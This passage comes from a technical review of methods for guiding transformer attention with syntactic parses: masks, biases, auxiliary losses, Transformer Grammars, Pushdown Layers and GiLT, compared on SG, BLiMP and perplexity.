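Suppose the parser wrongly identifies *cabinet* as the subject of *rattle*. A hard mask then sets the weight on *keys* to zero, however high its score. A soft bias of 2 in favour of *cabinet* reduces the weight on *keys* to 0.05, but the head can still compensate by learning to score *keys* higher. A score of 4 instead of 1 would give the two nouns equal weight. As the bias grows, it acts more like a hard mask because the head needs a higher score to offset it. With a bias of 5, *keys* would need a score of 7.

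Two results from Bugliarello and Okazaki suggest that the parse should guide attention loosely. A stricter version, in which a token could attend only to its head word, lowered validation BLEU from 24.6 to 22.4 for German to English and from 23.2 to 22.5 for English to German. Some of that loss may come from cutting off useful neighbours, not from parser errors. Hiding the parse for a random share of tokens during training, so that the model would not depend on it too much, raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.1 on one large English–German dataset.

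A model that can ignore the parse may learn to do so. Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, added parse-based vectors to the keys and values inside BERT's attention, which influences the scores without forbidding any pair of tokens. On the task of labeling who did what to whom, plain BERT scored 87.5, and trees based on human annotation raised that to 91.0. Trees from a parser that got 92.7% of the links right gave 87.5, and trees from a general-purpose parser that got 84.2% right gave 87.4. A model trained on the general-purpose parser's trees was much less sensitive to tree quality than one trained on the human-annotated trees. Being able to ignore bad parses protected performance, but it also removed nearly all the benefit of having parses.

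Several designs try to get some of both:

- *Syntax-aware local attention*, which *Syntactic Inductive Bias in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes, applies a hard mask but widens it, to make it likelier that a misparsed word keeps its true relatives. A learned gate then mixes the masked attention with ordinary attention, token by token.
- Dai, Sharoff and De Kamps, in *Graph-ic Improvements*, restrict attention to dependency neighbours only in a branch beside BERT, and leave BERT's own attention alone. They treat parser errors as noise that the model should learn to tolerate.
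- *Leveraging Grammar Induction for Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) multiplies the attention weights of an already trained model by 1 plus a probability from its grammar. A pair with probability 0 keeps its weight and a pair with probability 1 has it doubled. The reason for this caution is that strict new constraints might not suit a model trained without them.

*Beyond Sequence Order* (Riaz, Kim and Surdeanu, 2026) uses a bias whose size is learned during training. A parser gives each word coarse tags for the direction in which it attaches to the rest of the tree, and the model learns a vector for each tag. The bias on attention from one word to another is the dot product of the first word's query with a projection of the second word's tag vectors. It starts close to zero, so the model begins almost as an ordinary transformer and learns how much to use the tags.

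In a left-to-right model trained on news text, adding this bias to the attention score raised the SG result from 73.1 to 78.7. Using the bias to scale the part of the attention score that depends on the distance between two tokens raised the result further, to 80.6. When Riaz and colleagues removed the bias from only the first layer, the SG result fell to 73.5, which is consistent with the finding from translation that grammar helps most in the lowest layers.

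The parser reads the whole sentence before the model predicts any of it, so the tags on early words can reveal something about later ones. The model's perplexity fell from 18.6 to 17.0, but this was measured on text whose parse was already known, and ordinary models do not have that information. The SG score could benefit in the same way, since the parser also reads the word under test. On BLiMP, the model did slightly worse than the ordinary transformer (74.0 against 75.3).

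### How information gets around a mask

A hard mask blocks only the direct route between two tokens, and only in the heads and layers that use it. An unmasked head in the same layer can still carry information between them. Even if every head has the mask, information can pass between them through other tokens.

A zero attention weight from one word to another does not show that the second had no influence on the first. For example, in a model that reads the whole sentence at once, a hard mask might allow each word to attend only to itself and its neighbours in the dependency tree. The mask stops *rattle* from attending to *cabinet* but allows *keys* to do so, so after the first layer the vector for *keys* contains information about *cabinet*. In the second layer, *rattle* attends to *keys* and can pick up that information. Changing *cabinet* to another word could therefore change the final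 vector for *rattle*, even though the attention weight from *rattle* to *cabinet* is zero in both layers.

Let A be a table with a 1 for every allowed pair, including each token with itself, and 0 elsewhere. After L layers, token i can contain information from token j exactly when the entry for i and j in $A^{L}$ is above zero, meaning that a path of at most L links connects them. Researchers who restrict attention for speed use the same reasoning. *INTRA* (2026) treats a restricted attention layer as a directed graph along which information flows, and *Scout Before You Attend* (2026) calculates that if each block of text draws on τ others, it can reach up to the order of $\tau^{L}$ blocks after L layers. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) cites evidence that even in ordinary transformers without any mask, tokens in the middle of a text absorb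 the content of earlier ones and pass it on.

Trees make these detours short. No two words in the running sentence are more than three links apart. In the data of Brahma and colleagues, the longest path in a dependency tree averaged about 4 links for CoLA and 5 for MNLI, so a 12-layer BERT has more layers than such a path needs. If each word were linked only to its neighbours, the longest path would average about 10 links for CoLA and 19 for MNLI. A marker that attends to every token, and that every token can attend to, cuts the longest path to two links.

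The detours only partly replace direct attention, because the token in the middle has to fit the information it passes along into the same vector as its own. Brahma and colleagues found that masking the lower layers hurt performance more than masking the same number of upper ones. On MNLI, masking more than a few layers could make the model give the most common answer every time.

Left-to-right models have fewer indirect routes between words, because information can only move towards later words. *Keys* comes before *cabinet* and cannot attend to it, so it cannot pass information about *cabinet* on to *rattle*. The other tree links from *cabinet* connect it only to the earlier words *to* and *the*. If every head uses the dependency mask, no information from *cabinet* reaches *rattle*, however many layers the model has. But while generating a sentence, a left-to-right model has no finished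 parse from which to build such a mask, so some models generate the tree together with the words.

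## Training attention heads to follow a parse

A developer can train attention heads to follow a parse by adding a loss term that penalises them for departing from it. This changes the model's parameters, so only the training sentences need parses. After training, the developer can discard the parser and run the model as an ordinary transformer. A mask or a bias changes attention while the model runs, so it requires a parse of every input sentence.

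### An extra term in the loss

Most designs of this kind fit one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\big(S_i,A^{(h)}_i\big),\qquad D(S_i,A_i)=-\sum_j S_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting words or labels. H is the set of constrained heads, and n is the sentence length. $A^{(h)}_i$ is the row of attention weights that head h uses to update token i, and $S_i$ is a target row derived from the parse. D is the distance between the two rows, here cross-entropy, and λ scales the penalty.

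In *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, the head word of *keys* is *rattle*. For a model that reads the whole sentence at once, the target row for *keys* is therefore 1 for *rattle* and 0 for everything else. An attention head might score *cabinet* at 2, *rattle* at 1 and the other words at 0.

| | *cabinet* | *rattle* | Each other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
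| Weight minus target | 0.52 | −0.81 | 0.07 |
| Attention weight after one step | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The penalty is −log 0.19, or about 1.65. Its gradient with respect to each score is the weight minus the target, so training lowers the score of *cabinet* and raises that of *rattle*. Subtracting the whole gradient from the scores once would reduce the penalty to 0.85. Real training takes much smaller steps. It also adjusts the parameters that produce the scores, not the scores themselves, so the change carries over to other subjects and verbs.

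The penalty reaches zero only when *rattle* gets all the attention. If the task loss is lower when the head attends to other words, training ends in a compromise that depends on λ. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suppress syntactic attention by reversing the sign of such a term, which drives attention away from the parse.

### One head that works as a parser

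An early design applies this penalty to a single attention head. In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018) built a transformer that finds the verbs in a sentence and labels who did what to whom. In one attention head, they replaced the usual dot product with a dependency parser's scoring function, which puts an additional learned matrix between queries and keys. The attention weight from a word to its head word is treated as the probability of that link, and the penalty is the same as in the example. The root attends to itself. The other attention heads work as usual, free to attend to any word.

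During training, Strubell and colleagues always replace this head's attention with the correct parse tree, so the later layers learn to rely on its links. At test time, the model can use the head's own attention, or the user can replace it with the output of any parser without retraining.

They trained the model on news and tested it on both news and text from other sources. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 100. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while ELMo gives it a vector that depends on the context.

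| Model | News, GloVe | Other text, GloVe | News, ELMo | Other text, ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No syntax | 83.72 | 71.51 | 86.09 | 76.35 |
| Head's own parse | 83.61 | 71.91 | 86.55 | 78.05 |
| External parser's parse | 84.99 | 74.66 | 86.90 | 78.25 |

With GloVe vectors, the trained head gained almost nothing until the external parser's output replaced its own. That parser used ELMo vectors, so some of its advantage probably comes from better word vectors rather than better use of grammar. When the whole system used ELMo, the trained head accounted for most of the gain, which was small on news and larger elsewhere. Much of the paper's headline gain of 2.5 points over the previous best system on news also comes from the underlying network, since the version without syntax was already 1.2 points ahead.

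The swap also tests whether the model uses the parse. In 12% of the sentences, the external parser got the whole tree right and the head did not, and swapping in the parser's tree raised F1 from 74.3 to 77.0. In another 4%, the head got the whole tree right and the parser did not, and the swap lowered F1 from 79.7 to 77.7. The later layers evidently depend on the links they receive from this head, as expected after training on correct trees.

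### Three kinds of annotation, compared with brain recordings

The target does not have to be a dependency tree. Abdou (2021), in *Language Understanding in Humans and Artificial Neural Networks*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on text with three kinds of human annotation:

- Universal Dependencies, the dependency trees described earlier
- DM, a semantic dependency graph that links only content words
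- UCCA, a scheme based on cognitive linguistics, which Abdou converted from nested units to links between words

For each sentence, Abdou made a table with a 1 for every pair of words linked in the parse, ignoring the direction and label of the link. Training added a penalty, weighted by λ = 0.1, for mismatch between this table and the constrained heads' attention weights. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a word with three links can give each only a third on average, and the penalty cannot reach zero.

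Nobody knew how many heads to constrain, so Abdou tried 168 settings per scheme, from one head in the top layer to 12 of the 16 heads in all 24 layers. The remaining heads had no target. Abdou chose among the settings using a general measure of how well the word vectors spread out, without using the brain data. People had annotated the training sentences, so training did not need a parser, and the fine-tuned model does not need one either.

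The brain data came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and eight had read 384 short encyclopedia-style sentences. For each person, Abdou fitted a linear map from the recordings to the model's vectors and measured how well the map predicted the vectors of text left out of the fitting. The two baselines were the original BERT and a BERT fine-tuned on the same text without the penalty.

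All three guided models clearly beat both baselines on *Harry Potter*. They also beat the fine-tuned baseline on the short sentences, but their gain over the original BERT there was significant for seven of the eight readers with Universal Dependencies, four with DM and none with UCCA. Averaging over words may be part of the reason, because the advantage on *Harry Potter* also disappeared when Abdou averaged the word vectors into sentence vectors. Fine-tuning BERT to predict the graphs, as a parser does, consistently worsened its match with the recordings.

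DM did best on *Harry Potter* and on most tests of subject-verb agreement, followed by Universal Dependencies and then UCCA. This ranking doesn't establish which scheme is closest to human language processing, because the texts for each scheme came from different sources and differed in size. The DM texts contained about 800,000 words, compared with 255,000 for Universal Dependencies and 138,000 for UCCA. The baselines control for the text but not for the penalty, which might have helped even with meaningless links.

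Attention that follows grammar more closely does not always make a model more humanlike. During training, a model's predictions ordinarily fit human reading times increasingly well until about the time specialised attention heads form, including heads that match dependency links. The fit then stagnates or declines. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) used a training penalty to keep small GPT-2 models from forming these heads, which reduced the decline.

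### Targets for a left-to-right model

In a left-to-right model, *keys* cannot attend to its head word, because *rattle* comes later. Qian, Naseem and colleagues, in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, leave attention alone in one of their designs and add a loss for predicting the parse step by step from the model's vectors. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, keep the penalty on attention but choose a target that a left-to-right model can reach. When the model is about to predict word i+1, the target spreads attention over the earlier words according to their distance D from that next word in the tree:

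$$S_{ij}=\frac{e^{-D(i+1,\,j)}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{-D(i+1,\,k)}}$$

The word after *cabinet* is *rattle*. *Keys* is one link away from *rattle*, *The* and *cabinet* are two, and *to* and *the* are three. The target at *cabinet* is therefore about 0.50 for *keys*, 0.18 each for *The* and *cabinet*, and 0.07 each for *to* and *the*. The model has not yet seen *rattle*, and the sentence could have continued with *and*, which would attach elsewhere. The head has to learn to predict where the next word will attach, so its attention at *cabinet* is not a parse of the words so far.

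Yoshida and colleagues trained a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 1.8 million sentences of news. They constrained one of the model's 144 heads, in the last layer, and set λ to 0.5. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they added up the pieces' attention weights before comparing the sum with the target. After training, the model runs without a parser and requires no extra computation.

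| Source of the target | SG | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.7 | 47.5 |
| Dependency trees | 77.1 | 47.7 |
| Constituency trees | 75.8 | 45.5* |
| Constituency trees with two branches at every node | 73.0 | 45.6* |
| Random distances | 69.0 | 47.4 |
| Distances along the sentence | 70.1 | 47.3 |

*Different tokenization, so not comparable with the other perplexities.*

The random distances are the control that the brain study lacked. They had the same distribution as the real distances but no connection to the sentence, and the SG score fell when they were used, so the improvement with real distances comes from the grammatical information in them. Yoshida and colleagues ran each model only twice, but the two runs with dependency trees differed very little.

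Dependency trees helped most with agreement because they single out the subject. In the running sentence, *keys* is the only word one link from *rattle* in the dependency tree, while *The*, *keys* and *to* are all equally far from the verb in the constituency tree. Dependency trees did not help with garden-path sentences, which mislead a reader at first. The test for these sentences checks whether a model gives low probability to the words that surprise people, and the tree-trained model did worse than the plain one.

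Yoshida and colleagues constrained up to all 12 heads of the last layer, and up to one head in each of the 12 layers, but constraining a single head generally gave the best SG score. The score peaked at a λ of 0.5, while perplexity got steadily worse as λ rose.

The other 143 heads have no target and can carry any information, including grammatical information in some other form. It is surprising that giving one head in the last layer a target improves grammar so much. This may be because the penalty also changes the parameters of the layers below. The gain could then come from better vectors there, and the head itself might matter little to the final prediction. Switching the head off after training would help show whether the gain depends on it.

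*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) independently tested tree planting with less text, training small models on 10 million words chosen to resemble what a young child hears and reads. It compared tree planting with pretraining on nested brackets and with a preference for recent words that fades during training. Tree planting did best on BLiMP and two similar benchmarks. Part of that lead may come from the training format, because the tests consist of single sentences and only the tree-planted model was trained on single sentences, while the others were trained on longer chunks.

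Yang and colleagues also tested rules that children seem to learn from very little direct evidence. The differences between the methods were smaller and less consistent on these rules. Tree planting helped with forming questions and with pronouns such as *herself*, but not with the rule that excludes *What did Ruth who helped like the girl?*, in which *what* belongs inside the relative clause.

### Keeping phrases apart

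In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) apply a penalty based on constituency trees to the vectors that a few attention heads produce, rather than setting a target for the attention weights. The penalty is meant to make a phrase's representation largely independent of the words around it.

In a left-to-right model, the vector $h_j$ at word j can summarise everything up to that word. For a stretch of words from i to j, Nandi and colleagues measure how far $h_j$ is from pointing the same way as the vector just before the stretch, and how far the vector just after it is from pointing the same way as $h_j$. With vectors of length 1, this is a sum of two sines:

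$$\mathrm{ind}(i,j)=\sin\angle(h_j,h_{i-1})+\sin\angle(h_{j+1},h_j)$$

For *to the cabinet*, it compares the vector at *cabinet* with the one at *keys*, and the vector at *rattle* with the one at *cabinet*. Perpendicular vectors give the highest value. Any term that would need a word outside the sentence counts as zero.

The penalty is then computed from the top of the tree down. The whole sentence has six words, so it can be split in two at five places, and the correct split is between *cabinet* and *rattle*. Each possible split's score is the sum of the independence scores of its two parts. A softmax turns the five sums into shares, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the correct split's share, which is the same cross-entropy as before, applied to splits instead of words. The procedure repeats for *The keys to the cabinet* and then for the smaller phrases.

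Nandi and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on the same news corpus that Yoshida and colleagues used. They applied the penalty to two of the eight heads in layer 12, at every tenth training step.

| Trees in the penalty | BLiMP | SG | Perplexity, same corpus | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 | 49.1 |
| From a parser | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| Random | 73.4 | 71.8 | | |

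Random trees account for nearly half of the gain on BLiMP but none of the gain on SG, so the SG result is much better evidence that the model learned grammar from the trees. The Penn Treebank result is a mild test of the generalization to unfamiliar text that Nandi and colleagues claim, because both collections consist of *Wall Street Journal* articles.

The penalty reduces the amount of text a model needs. A penalised model trained on half the corpus scored 4.4 points higher on SG than an ordinary model trained on all of it. Trees for just 1% of the corpus were enough for some improvement. The penalty adds about 25% to training time, not counting the time spent parsing.

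The penalty also makes learning more reliable. On the artificial question task that Ahuja and colleagues studied, where ordinary transformers often move the wrong auxiliary, four small models averaged 99.6% with the penalty, compared with 42.1% without it. The models with the penalty reached that level after about 43,000 steps, while the ordinary models took 460,000 to reach their lower one.

After training, the model needs no parser and can produce parses itself. A tree can be extracted from the two constrained heads by choosing the highest-scoring split at each stage. These trees matched the hand-made ones in the Penn Treebank with an F1 of 88.4, compared with 94.7 for a dedicated parser. The other six heads in layer 12 and all the heads in other layers are unconstrained, and they do not all follow the tree. When Nandi and colleagues extracted trees from the same two head positions in each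 layer, the match was close to random in the first layer, rose until layer 12, and was close to random again by layer 16. They conclude that the last layers compute something non-syntactic from the phrases found at layer 12. A person can therefore read the tree at layer 12, but cannot read how the model then predicts the next word.

### Language models that are already large

Nandi and colleagues also applied their penalty to Sheared Llama, an existing language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They continued its training on the news corpus, with the penalty on six of the 24 heads in layer 16. The SG score rose from 80.7 to 83.9 without the penalty and to 85.5 with it. The BLiMP score rose from 73.6 to 80.7 without the penalty and to 81.9 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional text, and the penalty contributed much less than it did in the model trained from scratch.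 Nandi and colleagues suspect that patterns learned in large-scale training are hard to change.

The effect was larger when they fine-tuned Llama to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The penalty raised accuracy on the ordinary test from 65.9% to 68.1%. A harder test uses negation. For example, *The man does not own a mammal* implies that he does not own a dog, but not the reverse. The original model scored 50.3% on this test. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 1.9%, but fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it only to 43.5%. The penalty prevented most of the damage from a misleading shortcut, but 43.5% is not evidence that the model understands negation, because the test has only two possible correct answers.

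Recent work on models of this size mostly supplies grammar in other ways. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds a side branch to a trained model. Wang and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters in 12 configurations. These differ in how they write the tree into the token sequence and in which masks they use, but none penalises attention for departing from a parse.

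## Language models that build a parse as they write

Syntactic language models predict a sentence's structure along with its words, so they can use grammar while they generate text. They learn from sentences that a parser has analysed, and after training they produce their own parses.

### Words and brackets in one sequence

The most direct approach writes the constituency tree into the text as extra tokens. With labels on the closing brackets as well as the opening ones, the running sentence becomes:

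(S (NP (NP The keys NP) (PP to (NP the cabinet NP) PP) NP) (VP rattle VP) S)

This sequence has 18 tokens: six words, six opening brackets and six closing ones. The model predicts them one at a time, and at each step it can choose any word or bracket in its vocabulary. If x is the sentence, y is its tree, and $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the tokens of the combined sequence, the joint probability of sentence and tree is

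$$p(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

With standard attention, this is an ordinary transformer trained on text with brackets added. The brackets can make words easier to predict. After *cabinet*, three closing brackets end the subject and an opening bracket starts a verb phrase, so the next word is very likely to be a verb. *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 models of this kind with 100 word-only models, each trained from a different random starting point on 40 million words of news. The brackets lowered average perplexity from 31.2 to 29.8 and raised the SG score from 69.5 to 80.2.

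### Summing over parses

The joint probability p(x, y) includes the cost of predicting the tree, so it is not comparable with the probability that an ordinary model gives to the words alone. The probability of the words is the sum over parses mentioned earlier:

$$p(x)=\sum_{y}p(x,y)$$

Even if every phrase has exactly two parts and no label, a six-word sentence has 42 possible trees and a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. Nobody can compute the full sum over trees for real sentences.

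For a finished sentence, Sartran and colleagues use a separate parser to propose 300 trees, then add up the probabilities the model assigns to them. Suppose the model assigns the correct tree of the running example a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹², the tree that treats *cabinet rattle* as a compound noun 1 × 10⁻¹², and all other trees together 1 × 10⁻¹². The sum over all trees is 10⁻¹¹, which gives a perplexity of 68. If the parser proposes only the first two trees, the sum is 9 × 10⁻¹² and the estimated perplexity is 69.

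SG tests require the probability of a word given only the words before it. Most researchers estimate this with a beam, a set of unfinished parses (often 300) that the program extends token by token, keeping the most probable ones. A simple beam works badly because the model chooses from few brackets but tens of thousands of words, so a parse that has just added a word looks far less probable than one that has just opened another bracket. Word-synchronous beam search fixes this by comparing only parses that contain the same number of words. The probability of the next word is then the beam's total probability after that word divided by the total before that word. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, also had to limit the number of opening brackets in a row, because their models tended to produce long runs of them.

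### How Transformer Grammars compose phrases

Transformer Grammars use the same brackets but add a hard mask. The model condenses each finished phrase into one vector, and later tokens can attend to that vector but not to the words inside the phrase. The program that builds the mask keeps a stack, a list of the tokens currently visible.

A closing bracket has to do two things, condense the phrase and predict what comes next, and these require different masks. Sartran and colleagues therefore put every closing bracket into the sequence twice, which lengthens the running example from 18 tokens to 24. The model makes no prediction at the first copy, so the second copy costs no probability. The procedure is as follows:

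1. A word or an opening bracket goes onto the stack and attends to everything there, including itself. This is STACK attention.
2. The first copy of a closing bracket attends only to itself, the matching opening bracket and the phrase's children, which are the words and smaller phrases directly inside it. This is COMPOSE attention, and the result is the phrase's vector.
3. The opening bracket and the children leave the stack, and the phrase's vector takes their place. No later token can attend to the children.
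4. The second copy of the closing bracket attends to the new stack and predicts the next token.

This is the mask for *The keys* and the token after it, without the start-of-text marker. A tick means the token in that row may attend to the token in that column.

| Token being updated | (S | (NP | (NP | The | keys | NP) 1st | NP) 2nd | (PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
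| keys | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| NP), first copy | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| NP), second copy | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| (PP | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |

When the model chooses between *rattle* and *rattles*, it can attend only to the opening bracket of the sentence, the vector for the whole subject, and the opening bracket of the verb phrase. The mask hides both *cabinet*, which could mislead the model, and *keys*, so the model can get the agreement right only if the subject's vector records that the subject is plural.

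Information needs several layers to get that far. In the first layer, information about *keys* enters the vector for *The keys*. In the second, it enters the vector for the whole subject, and in the third, the verb phrase's bracket can read it. *Cabinet* is one phrase deeper, so it needs four layers. The models have 16 layers, so only very deeply nested sentences are a problem.

The mask also allows a phrase's vector to contain information from outside the phrase. *Cabinet* may attend to the finished phrase *The keys*, so after two layers its vector can contain information about *keys*, which COMPOSE attention can pass on to the vector for *the cabinet*. Sartran and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because later tokens always have a shorter route to the same information.

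### What the mask adds to the brackets

Most of the improvement on SG comes from the brackets. The full Transformer Grammar scored 82.5, compared with 80.2 for a model trained on the same bracketed text without the mask, and its perplexity was slightly worse (30.3 against 29.8). The improvement also depends on correct trees. When Sartran and colleagues trained Transformer Grammars on three kinds of systematically distorted trees, SG fell to between 52 and 57, well below the word-only model.

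The mask hurts prediction most in longer texts. On whole documents, perplexity was 26.3 for Transformer Grammars, 22.1 for a model with brackets but no mask, and 23.1 for a model with words alone. The mask reduces each earlier sentence to a single vector, from which a name or technical term is hard to recover. This explanation fits the results. Compared with the unmasked model, Transformer Grammars lost about eleven times as much log probability on rare words as on frequent ones, and they lost more on words that had appeared in an earlier sentence than on new words.

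Zhao, Xve and colleagues tested the hiding step separately. They built eight pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differed only in whether the children stayed visible after composition. Hiding them worsened perplexity in all eight pairs. In the pair closest to the original design, it raised perplexity from 18.1 to 22.3 and lowered SG from 78.1 to 75.6. But hiding raised SG by up to 2.3 points when every phrase in the tree had exactly two parts. They argue that a bottleneck helps only if the model composes phrases well, and that two parts are easier to compose than five. In all four pairs that they tested on summarization, the model with visible children wrote better summaries. With larger models, Wang and colleagues likewise found that ordinary attention over bracketed text generally matched or beat the masks.

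### The dependency version

Zhao, Lou and Tu (2024), in *Dependency Transformer Grammars*, replace the brackets with tokens that draw dependency links. A left arc makes the newest unattached word the head word of the one before it, and a right arc does the reverse. For the dependency tree of the running sentence, the model writes:

The, keys, *left arc*, to, the, cabinet, *left arc*, *left arc*, *right arc*, rattle, *left arc*

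The first left arc attaches *The* to *keys*. The two left arcs after *cabinet* make *the* and *to* its dependents, and the right arc attaches *cabinet* to *keys*. A last arc connects *rattle* to the root. Each arc token appears twice, for the same reason as the closing brackets. The first copy attends only to the two words it links, and its vector replaces both on the stack. Zhao, Lou and Tu also feed the head word's own embedding back in with the arc, so the new vector is an updated version of the head word, not a summary of a phrase. When the model predicts *rattle*, the only word left on the stack is *keys*, which determines the verb's form.

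| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 14.8 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Arc tokens, ordinary attention | 14.4 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| Arc tokens, masked attention | 14.9 | 76.1 | 83.9 |

As with the brackets, the structural tokens account for most of the gain on SG. The mask (together with a new way of encoding positions) adds 2.8 points there but worsens the other two measures. Zhao, Lou and Tu suggest that BLiMP also tests knowledge of meaning, which the mask makes harder to acquire.

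### A tape of depths instead of brackets

Structural tokens make sequences two to four times as long, and a model trained on ordinary text hasn't been trained on them. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced Pushdown Layers, which keep the parse outside the text, on a tape that stores one number for each word, its depth in the parse so far.

Each time the model predicts a word, an additional component selects which earlier phrase the word completes, if any. The word first merges with the phrase just before it, then with the one before that, until it reaches the selected phrase. Each merge adds 1 to the depth of every word involved.

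| New word | Merges with | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | rattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | nothing | 0 | | | | | |
| keys | The | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| to | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| the | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| cabinet | the; to; The keys | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | |
| rattle | the whole subject | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The decision at *cabinet* is partly a guess. If the sentence continues with *in the hall*, *cabinet* should merge only with *the* for now. Beam search can keep both possibilities open.

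The model has a learned vector for each depth and adds it to the word's hidden state before computing the key. If $e_{kj}$ is the vector for the depth of word j when the model is updating word k, the attention score (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$) is

$$s_{kj}=q_k\cdot W_K(h_j+e_{kj})=q_k\cdot W_K h_j+q_k\cdot W_K e_{kj}$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary score. The second is a learned soft bias like that of Riaz and colleagues, but based on a word's depth instead of its tags. Just before the verb, *keys* has depth 2 and *cabinet* has depth 3, so a head can learn to favour the correct noun, but it doesn't have to, and it can still attend to *cabinet*.

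Murty and colleagues reported an SG score of 82.3 for their model, against 69.5 for a plain transformer, with almost the same perplexity (19.9 and 20.1). Its parses matched the hand-made trees of the Penn Treebank with an F1 of 95.3, after conversion to two-part phrases, so a person inspecting a parse sees a conventional one. On three agreement tests, the model also gave less attention to the misleading noun than the plain transformer did, averaged over all layers. This fits the intended mechanism, but Murty and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention changed the verb.

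### Features from a growing graph

Depth works well for describing a tree, but it is not enough for a semantic dependency graph, in which a word can have several heads. *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph during generation and adds three of its features to the keys. For each new word, the model scores every possible link to and from the earlier words. It then predicts how many links the word should get and adds that many, starting with the highest scores. If the model decided on each link separately, the number of combinations for the beam to search would grow exponentially, whereas predicting the count leaves only a handful.

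The features use different weights for the two directions of a link, 10 for leaving a head and 1 for arriving at a dependent:

- *Degree* is the weighted number of a word's links.
- *Distance* is the weighted length of the shortest path from the current word. A step from head to dependent costs 10, and a step from dependent to head costs 1.
- *Depth* is the number of steps to the root of the graph plus one, or 0 for a word with no connection to the root yet.

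Take a simplified graph in which *to* is the head of both *keys* and *cabinet*, and leave out the determiners. At *cabinet*, just before the verb, the features are:

| Word | Degree | Distance from *cabinet* | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| to | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| cabinet | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the depths are 0 because the main verb, which will connect the words to the root, has not yet appeared. So far, the two nouns differ only in distance.

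GiLT has a learned embedding for each value of each feature and combines the three into one vector, which takes the place of $e_{kj}$ in the score equation above:

$$s_{kj}=q_k\cdot W_K(h_j+e_{kj}),\qquad e_{kj}=f\big(\text{degree}_j,\ \text{distance}_{kj},\ \text{depth}_j\big)$$

The function f is a separate linear projection for each layer. Huang and colleagues trained GiLT on several kinds of graph and compared it with plain transformers and their own reimplementation of Pushdown Layers. The BLiMP scores cover a tenth of the benchmark.

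| Model | Perplexity | SG | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 14.8 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| Larger plain transformer | 14.7 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| Pushdown Layers | 14.6 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| GiLT, Prague semantic graphs | 14.9 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| GiLT, DM semantic graphs | 14.9 | 76.3 | 74.9 |
| GiLT, predicate–argument graphs | 15.0 | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| GiLT, dependency trees | 15.5 | 72.3 | 76.1 |

The best version of GiLT gains 7.6 points on SG with almost no increase in perplexity. The larger plain model has slightly more parameters than GiLT and gains nothing, so size does not explain the result. The gain could still come partly from the extra training signal, because GiLT learns to predict links as well as words. That alone might improve its vectors, even if the features never reached the attention scores. A plain transformer trained on the same two tasks would test this. Murty and colleagues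 ran such a control for Pushdown Layers, but only on artificial strings of brackets.

Removing any one of the three features lowered SG to between 73.8 and 75.3. The choice of graph mattered about as much. With plain dependency trees, GiLT was hardly better than the baseline on SG, although Dependency Transformer Grammars scored 81.2 with such trees in the same comparison. Huang and colleagues think GiLT's features make poor use of the special properties of trees. They also point out that the Prague graphs have the fewest links per sentence, so the model learns from fewer parser errors.

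Pushdown Layers gained only 2.5 points on SG in this comparison, against nearly 13 in the original paper. The code, exact scoring and baseline all differed. Plain transformers trained on this news corpus score from 64.1 to 76.6 on SG in the papers discussed here, so comparisons across papers don't mean much.

GiLT is faster than models with structural tokens. Without a beam, it generated 43 tokens per second, compared with 53 for a plain transformer and 24 for Dependency Transformer Grammars. With a beam of 100 parses, GiLT generated 9 tokens per second and Dependency Transformer Grammars less than one. GiLT can also start from an existing model because it does not change the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues added their layers to the upper half of GPT-2 Medium and continued training on the news corpus. SG rose from 79.4 to 85.5, but it also rose to 84.6 with continued training alone.

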